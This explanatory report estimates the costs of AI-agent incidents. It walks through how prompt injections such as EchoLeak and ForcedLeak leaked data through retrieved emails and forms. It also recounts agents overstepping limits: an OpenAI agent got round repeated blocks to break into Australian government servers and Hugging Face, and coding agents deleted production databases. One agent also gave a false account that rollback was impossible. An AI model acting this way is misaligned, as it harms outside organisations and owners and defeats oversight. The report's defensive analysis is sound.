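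Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

That total is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the models have. Many of the successes may be variations on one idea, because some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that red-teaming in general has this problem, since a large set of successful attacks can consist of one attack repeated many times. In the research Zorz covers, training agents on more attacks even left them easier to hijack.

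Newer models have since replaced those in the competition. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a July post about an automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. Such tests can no longer distinguish between strong models, but a person who invents a new attack may still get through. Gray Swan relaunched its contest for agents in October, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

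### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the attacker would need 139 attempts. If each attempt cost as much as the transfer to the bunq account, 139 attempts would cost €2.78.

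Real attempts are not independent, however. Yang and colleagues report both the average success rate and the share of vulnerabilities for which at least one of the eight techniques worked. In every case, the formula predicts a higher share than they observed.

| Model | Success per attempt | Predicted share broken in eight independent attempts | Share actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 99.6% | 86.0% |
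| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 92.0% | 57.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 76.4% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 42.6% | 26.2% |

An agent that resists one technique in a given situation is more likely to resist the next, so the formula overstates the danger of repetition. Repetition still multiplied the attacker's chances by about three for Sonnet and four for Haiku. The table also shows that attacks succeeded less often per attempt against Haiku than against Sonnet, but broke more vulnerabilities overall.

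Attackers can do better than repeating attempts at random. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. But when the researchers ran a selected set of attacks against the models, the success rate approached 100% for most models within ten tries. The 3.4% average included everything participants tried while learning, a stage that someone who obtains a working attack can skip.

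An attacker on the web doesn't need to try the same agent twice, because many agents may read one page. Suppose 10,000 agents with permission to pay read a page and 0.5% of them follow its injected instruction to pay. The 50 resulting payments would total $150 at $3 each, or $250,000 at $5,000 each. A hard limit of $100 per payment would stop the $5,000 payments but not the $3 ones. Requesting small amounts may therefore help an attacker avoid both spending limits and human attention.

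An average failure rate can also hide large differences in risk between users. In Zscaler's test, four of the 26 models, about 15%, made the payment. A company whose agents all run on one of those four could lose money repeatedly to the same page, while a company using another model might lose nothing.

### From a success rate to a sum of money

For attacks that make agents pay, the money lost depends on three quantities:

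gross loss ≈ (agents reached that can pay) × (share that obey) × (average amount each sends)

A laboratory test estimates only the share of agents that obey an injection, under conditions that may differ from those in actual use. Zscaler removed spending limits to measure the greatest possible exposure, but a cautious company would set them. Khodayari and colleagues asked for summaries, and a model that obeys an injection to change its writing style might still refuse to send money. Even tests that rebuild reported incidents measure how often an attack works, while the amount at stake depends on the original system's permissions.

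Neither the web searches nor the tests show how many agents with payment credentials visited malicious pages, or how much money was lost in each successful attack. The amount depends on each owner's spending limits and on what the attacker asks for, and any recovery would reduce the net loss. In a success rate, a $3 licence fee and a transfer of $150,000 or more, like the one from Grok's wallet, each count as one success.

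## Data exposed through Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Australian Medicare portal

An agent with no access to money can still cost an organisation a great deal by exposing data. In 2025 researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send a stranger almost anything the user could read, including confidential data. The attack has no known victims. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal while researching a question about medicine spending, with no attacker involved. Investigators have found no sign that it read anyone's medical records.

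### How an incoming email could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's emails and files for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Some of those emails come from strangers, which leaves Copilot open to indirect prompt injection.

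The attack began with an email containing instructions for the model. If the user later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved the email together with the user's own confidential material. The model could then follow the email's instructions and put some of that material into a web address in its answer. Whoever runs a web server can see the full address of each request, including any data added to the end, so the attacker could collect the material from the server's records.

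Copilot's permission system did not prevent this. It stops Copilot from showing users files they are not entitled to see, but here the user was entitled to see everything and the sender of the email was not. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, who objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. According to Information Security Buzz, they call this type of flaw an "LLM Scope Violation".

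*Trust No AI*, a 2024 paper on prompt injection, describes an earlier Copilot flaw that exposed data only if the victim clicked a link. A phishing email could make Copilot gather data from the inbox and hide it in the link, using characters that the user could not see. According to the paper, a researcher discovered the flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July.

The press called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the user's software contacted the address automatically, much as an email program loads a picture. The user still had to ask Copilot something, or Copilot would not have retrieved the email. But that is ordinary use of the product, and training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have protected a company.

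In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) says that a dozen products had already had similar flaws. He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An office assistant is of little use without private data and can hardly avoid outside emails, so the way to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon did this with its assistant Amazon Q for Business, which stopped displaying links after researchers found a similar leak. However, any feature that contacts an outside address may provide another way to send data out.

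### The fix and the known harm

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison, and Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Customers were exposed for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw, plus however long it had existed before then. Microsoft published its advisory in June as CVE-2025-32711 and rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* points out that the risk came with the standard settings, so customers could be exposed without having made a mistake.

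Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the servers and is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in reporting no exploitation. Its customers would have struggled to check, because a victim would have seen only an assistant answering a question, with no warning.

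*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes the attack in its subtitle as the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit. The product was real, but EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims and a confirmed loss of zero. The score of 9.3 reflects how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. Converting it into an expected financial loss would require knowing how many attackers would have tried.

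Researchers have since found similar flaws in products that companies use to build their own agents. In September 2025 the security firm Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, which affected Agentforce, Salesforce's system for agents that work with customer records. A stranger could hide instructions in a company's online enquiry form, and an agent that later processed the enquiry could send customer data outside the company. Salesforce let its software contact only trusted addresses, but the list included an expired domain, which Noma bought for about $5. Salesforce then tightened the restriction. In 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, reported that both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio could be attacked through forms. Microsoft had patched the Copilot Studio flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in January. These attacks, too, were demonstrations by researchers.

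### A research question that led into a government server

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that administers it, publishes spending figures through a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public parts of this website.

At the time, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, which was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI gives such models research questions of the kind users might ask and expects them to find the answers in published statistics. In this case, the question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and acknowledged that its models had accessed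 government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the statement.

In Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese dated the task to 18 June and said that the agent met repeated blocks and found a way around them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the breach between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could make the Medicare portal's server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password.

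OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figures throughout. A human researcher with the same question would probably have emailed the agency or given up. The agent treated the refusals as obstacles, and nothing in its environment stopped it from trying other ways to get the figures. This was an unintended action, like Lobstar Wilde's gift of crypto tokens. But Lobstar Wilde gave away the contents of its own wallet, while this agent harmed an agency that had never deployed it or given it a credential.

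Services Australia could have prevented the access by fixing the flaw in its portal, if it had known about the flaw, and OpenAI could have done so by restricting the agent's internet access. A model could have practised research on a stored copy of public web pages without connecting to anyone's server. According to Gibson, OpenAI has since added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access.

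### What the agents reached

OpenAI's review found activity that affected four Australian organisations, some much more seriously than others. The table is based on the company's statement as Gibson reproduces it.

| Organisation | How the agents got in or obtained data | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands on the server through a flaw in the portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; they also wrote files |
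| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Made requests through a public crime-mapping tool | Configuration, operational logs and website metadata |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an access key that they found exposed | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Used outside browsing and download services; attempts to bypass access controls failed | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |

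OpenAI says that none of this included records of individual patients, clients or people in the crime data. It is unclear whether the Victorian material should have been accessible, and OpenAI says that this depends on the policies of the agency that holds it.

OpenAI's accounts of the Medicare breach differ on whether the model accessed credentials. In its first email to Services Australia, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had done so. In a statement 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The later account is more likely to be right, because OpenAI had had longer to investigate and had no reason to exaggerate the incident. The difference affects the cost because an agency has to replace a credential that an outsider has obtained, even if nobody has misused it.

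Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was in New York, calls the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics. He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with an outsider running commands on the server and writing files to it. Albanese had made the narrower claim that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network, and OpenAI's later statement is consistent with that.

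### Why the government learned of it in September

OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts at 84 days after the breach. For up to eight weeks of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It began reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity in July, after other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The review covered billions of runs, and by 12 August the security team had documented the Medicare incident.

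OpenAI took another four weeks to send its email. The company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems. Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

The government also lost time. According to Information Age, Services Australia's security team checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team began validating the report the following Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. The agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered in the email to brief the agency's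 security staff, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

The delay probably made little difference to what the OpenAI agent obtained, since the company found no evidence that the agent had kept its access. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, so for almost 13 weeks after the breach, anyone else who discovered it could have used it, perhaps to look for something more valuable than spending statistics. A short warning in mid-August would have let the agency fix the flaw about a month earlier, even if OpenAI had not finished its investigation.

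### The government's response

Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time, and set up a taskforce led by his department. He also referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that after OpenAI apologised, Albanese described the company as constructive and open with the government. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before the committee in Sydney on 6 October.

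On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, so the article's headline overstates the result. The review also raised the option of making it an offence to fail to prevent such an incident. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Information Age reports that the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

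### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected its intruders much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability went looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). They entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). According to Hugging Face's announcement, the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but the company found no tampering with public models or datasets (quoted in OODA Loop, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). At that point it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion, and staff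 then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events and reconstruct it. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

### How exposed data turns into costs

The cost of a data exposure has several parts. Roughly,

cost ≈ investigation + repairs and new credentials + (people to notify × cost per notice) + legal claims + lost business

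Investigation is the first expense, and an organisation has to pay for it even if the intruder took nothing of value. At Services Australia, security staff validated OpenAI's report and worked on repairs, and analysts continued overnight. The Australian Signals Directorate assisted with a forensic investigation. OpenAI had to search its records of past runs, and Hugging Face had to reconstruct thousands of actions. The organisations describe this work in days, agencies and logged events rather than in dollars, so any total for either intrusion would be a guess.

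Creating a new key takes minutes, but replacing a credential can take much longer because staff must also find and update every program that uses the old one, or those programs will stop working. They cannot safely delay this, because an intruder who still has a working key can return after the original flaw is fixed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face case and advises organisations to monitor the credentials and machine identities that turn an initial foothold into a breach. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their tokens, and the time they spent doing so would not appear in the company's accounts.

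Privacy laws generally require notices only when an incident involves personal information. The data exposed in the Medicare case included no individual records, so the government avoided the cost of what could have been a very large mailing, and patients lacked the most obvious basis for compensation claims. Microsoft's assurance that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw helped its customers in a similar way. Without it, a company that could not rule out a leak might have had to examine months of Copilot use and warn its own clients.

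Lost business is the hardest cost to measure. Services Australia loses no customers because Australians cannot take their Medicare cover to a competitor, but a software company might lose contracts without learning that a security flaw was the reason. Legal claims can arrive years after the exposure.

Good logs can considerably reduce the cost of a data leak. Suppose the hypothetical bicycle wholesaler's agent can read 8,000 customer records, and an injected instruction makes it send some of them to a stranger. An investigator works 60 hours at $200 an hour, for $12,000. Replacing a dozen credentials takes two hours each at $100 an hour, for $2,400. If the wholesaler can't tell which records were sent, it has to notify all 8,000 customers at $2 each, for $16,000. The total is $30,400 before any legal claims or lost business. If complete logs prove that the agent sent only 80 records, the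 notices cost $160 and the total falls to $14,560. The wholesaler may also lose fewer customers, because the other 7,920 don't receive a notice.

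## Production systems taken down at PocketOS and Amazon

An organisation that recovers deleted data may still be unable to serve its customers in the meantime. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and customer records. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Press reports have also blamed Amazon's own AI tools for outages in December 2025 and March 2026, but Amazon disputes much of that account.

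### One request to the hosting provider

The fullest description of the PocketOS deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Crane was angry and had already contacted lawyers, so his judgements about blame need checking, but the hosting provider, Railway, confirms the main sequence of events.

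Crane had set Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software meant to be separate from the production version that customers use. It came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

To do that, the agent needed access to Railway, so it searched for a credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request with the token, and Railway's software deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

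The backups were lost at the same time because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would delete them. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old.

It remains unclear why an agent working in staging deleted production storage. The two environments may have shared a volume, which would be a weakness in PocketOS's setup, or the agent may have picked the wrong volume, which would be the agent's error.

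### Dates, downtime and recovery

Published dates for the deletion differ by up to three days. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon" and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so it happened on Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the same date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April, which may reflect when the press reported the story. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), implies 25 April, the day of Crane's post.

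The OECD entry also describes a 30-hour outage, but the service was probably down for somewhat less time. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time between the deletion and his writing about it, and by then he had restored the old backup and customers could use the software again. The missing data took longer to recover.

Reservations and new customer accounts from the previous three months were gone. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor Stripe was still billing them, and he expected fixing the mismatch to take weeks. This account of the disruption comes from Crane alone. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently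 Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that no car-rental disasters made the news that weekend, but a dispute involving a few dozen customers would probably not have been reported.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday 26 April. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Railway had kept "disaster backups" at another site. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion request had also removed the backups from the customer's view, so they looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer got everything back.

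PocketOS waited about two days for a recovery that took half an hour, and it is unclear why. Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and that Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". After the recovery, however, Crane praised Cooper for stepping in as soon as he found out. If the first account is right, Cooper, who heads Railway, knew about the deletion on Friday, and the delay arose somewhere inside the company.

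Almost no data was therefore lost in the end. The incident still cost money, because the recovery came after a weekend of emergency work, but neither PocketOS nor its customers have published a figure.

### What would have prevented the loss

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. Many readers blamed Crane. The model, the coding tool, the hosting provider and the customer each did something that helped cause the loss or made it larger. It is more certain for some of them than for others that a change would have helped.

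The model would have deleted nothing if it had stopped at the mismatch and asked Crane what to do. Crane points out that he had bought what he considered the best model available and given it explicit safety rules, so he could not have chosen a better one at the time. Newer models may well be less prone to this, which researchers have since tested by rebuilding such incidents, but a better model only makes the deletion less likely.

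Cursor, the coding tool, could have held the request until Crane approved it. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails against actions that could "alter or destroy production environments". But the agent sent an ordinary web request from the command line, a method programmers use for many harmless purposes. A filter or a person would have had to read the request's contents to recognise the deletion, and a person might have approved it anyway because it seemed to concern only staging.

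Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have replied publicly in the days after the deletion. ABC News had asked both for comment, Live Science was waiting for an answer from Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. The closest Cursor has come to stating a position is a reply on its forum about a different case, *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*. Cursor advised the user to turn off automatic running of commands or require manual approval for destructive ones, and said its engineers were working on better guardrails. This advice suggests that much of the responsibility lies with the user's settings, but the accounts of the PocketOS deletion don't establish whether Crane had automatic running switched on.

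A delay before deletion would most reliably have saved the data, and Railway, the hosting provider, already had one on its website. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, during which the customer could cancel. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backups. If that had been in place on 24 April, Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes of noticing it, regardless of what the agent had been trying to do or which token it had found.

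Railway's staff knew about the gap, although Cooper's description of the API route as a "legacy endpoint" makes it sound like an oversight. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's. A Railway employee answers that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation states, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the website.

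Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message. This would probably have worked too, but it would be a nuisance for the many automated programs that legitimately create and delete storage unattended. Abdelwahab says these programs rely on the API doing what they request. A delay suits them better because they can keep running while the old volume sits unused for two days.

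Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab says that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to staging could not have touched production. But Crane's token existed to manage the domains of live services, so he needed to limit what it could do, and Railway's restrictions only limit where a token works. A token restricted to the production project might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

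PocketOS left a powerful credential in a file that its agent could read. Removing this token would have prevented the deletion. One participant in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by sungkhum, thought that anyone who avoided this mistake "should be fine". That is too strong, because an agent may need some credential for its work. Crane had already said that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

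Crane had less excuse for the backups. Railway had documented what would happen to them, and a nightly copy at another company would have limited the loss to a day's reservations even if everything else had failed. It would also have protected PocketOS from problems unrelated to AI, such as a billing dispute with Railway or an employee's mistake. Another participant in the same thread reported adding a separate backup after reading Crane's post.

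An alert would have achieved very little here because, as with a single large transfer, the harm was complete after one request.

Crane also worried about a newer Railway service that lets agents manage a customer's systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. He believed it had the same weaknesses as the API. Abdelwahab says the service uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, and that the customer chooses which projects it can reach. This is an improvement on a permanent token in a file. He also claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", but this does not follow, because an agent can still make a bad choice among the permitted tools.

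### The agent's written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented the reply as an on-the-record admission, and it became the best-known part of the story.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers any other request, by producing text that fits what came before. An abject apology fits very well after a set of rules, a disastrous deletion and an upset user. Live Science adds that models tend to please the people they are talking to. Gizmodo's writer doubted that anyone who had just watched a chatbot help cause a disaster could expect it to "accurately apportion fault".

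Some of the agent's reply can be checked. Railway confirms the request, and Crane showed his rules file to an interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. (ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, and its article ends by recommending it.) The agent's claim that it guessed is harder to check because it concerns why the agent acted. Anything the agent wrote before sending the request would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The interviewer also asked Crane whether the explanation came from the original session or a new one, since a new session would have been interpreting the original session's log.

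The reply seems to overstate the agent's disobedience. The rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent applied the rule to the deletion anyway, which fits the rule's purpose but goes beyond its wording. ServiceNow, however, describes the rules file as prohibiting destructive commands in general. Either way, the rules were only text for the model to read, and nothing enforced them.

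### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Two earlier deletions followed a similar course. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress on X. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried and the rollback worked.

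Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. This prevents the agent from accessing live data while it is experimenting, even if it ignores an instruction.

The DataTalks.Club case, from early 2026, suggests that human approval may not be enough to prevent such losses. Alexey Grigorev, who runs this community for people learning data skills, was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a written description. He had moved to a new computer without the file in which Terraform records what already exists, so the agent created duplicates. He asked it to clean them up and then supplied the old file, which described the real production system. The agent proposed having Terraform remove everything. Grigorev wrote that this had looked logical to him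 and that he did not stop it. The command deleted the course platform's database, which held about two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored the database about a day later. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He upgraded his support plan to get help quickly, which raised his AWS bill by about 10%. The increase is small but clearly stated, and few owners have published any cost.

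All three owners recovered their data after first believing, or being told, that it was gone. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the hosting company had a copy that neither the agent nor the customer could reach. Both were lucky, and a company should not count on such a copy without confirming that it exists. Early reports of such incidents, written before the hosting company has responded, will therefore tend to overstate the permanent loss.

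### Amazon's Kiro tool and the interruption of December 2025

Larger companies have more safeguards than PocketOS, but they use agents on systems with more customers. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire.

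Amazon confirmed an interruption on the day of the report, according to Reuters, and then published a rebuttal. It said the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that AWS assigns to a person or program. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, located in mainland China. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

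In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that an engineer was using Kiro or that Kiro deleted the environment. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, a discussion thread, reproduces part of the newspaper's report, in which Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon afterwards made peer review, the step the employees said had been missing, mandatory for access to production.

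Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether to call Kiro the cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This is true of the permissions, since a narrower role would also have stopped a careless engineer or a faulty script. But the permissions only made the deletion possible. According to the newspaper, it was Kiro that chose to delete the environment as the way to make a change. An engineer with the same role might have known that the system was in use and looked for a less destructive way. One AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which is compatible with either view.

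The reported duration comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted. Nobody has published a loss figure. The loss was probably small, since customers could still run their systems and would mainly have been unable to see their spending charts.

There seems to have been a second incident, though which part of Amazon it affected is disputed. The Decoder, summarising the same report, says that several Amazon employees confirmed another disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

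### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had much more expensive problems in the first week of March. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), including one on Thursday 5 March that left shoppers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours.

The reported figures come from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, Amazon shoppers saw wrong delivery times when they put items in their carts. According to an excerpt in the forum post *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, this led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors, and an internal review named Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the primary contributors. According to OpenClawAI, a blog that summarises the same reporting, an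 outage on 5 March cut North American orders by 99%, a loss of 6.3 million orders, after someone bypassed the company's safety checks when deploying code.

In its reply to the coverage, Amazon said that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

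An internal Amazon briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. It may have been removed because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

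| Incident | Reported effect | AI's role according to the press | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer | 13-hour interruption in one region | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | User error through a misconfigured role |
| 2 March 2026, shopping site | Nearly 120,000 lost orders | Q was a primary contributor | Probably the one incident that it links to inaccurate AI advice |
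| 5 March 2026, shopping site | 6.3 million lost orders over about six hours | Part of a reported trend, with no specific AI error described | No AI-written code in any of the incidents |

The accounts are consistent if the bad advice dates from 2 March. Amazon does not date it, but the internal review attributes that day's errors to Q, while the summaries of the 5 March outage describe a failure to follow deployment procedures. On this reading, about 120,000 lost orders have a documented link to AI, just under 2% of the 6.4 million lost on the two days. The published evidence does not support headlines that attribute the whole week's losses to AI. The trend described in the briefing note may be real, but nobody outside Amazon can examine the months of incidents it covers.

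If the incident of 2 March is the one Amazon describes, an engineer acted on a tool's advice, so even that incident was not an agent's unintended action in the way the PocketOS deletion was. The engineer was the human check that companies often rely on, and presumably missed the error because the advice looked sound. Limiting the tool's permissions would not have helped, but an up-to-date wiki would have, as would a test that compared the new delivery times with the old ones before customers saw them.

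### How downtime becomes money

The number of hours offline says little about the cost. A rough sum is

cost ≈ (missed sales × share never made up × profit margin) + restoration work + refunds and credits + future profit from customers who leave

The first term matters most to a shop. "Lost orders" usually means the difference between the orders a company expected and those it received, but some shoppers order later. For illustration, if an average order is worth $40, the 6.3 million orders lost on 5 March would have a sales value of $252 million. If customers placed two-thirds of them later, and Amazon would have made $4 of profit on each of the rest, the lost profit would be $8.4 million. Under the same assumptions, the 120,000 orders lost on 2 March would represent $4.8 million of sales and $160,000 of lost profit. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says that the outages hurt Amazon's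 revenue and reputation, but neither it nor Amazon gives a dollar amount.

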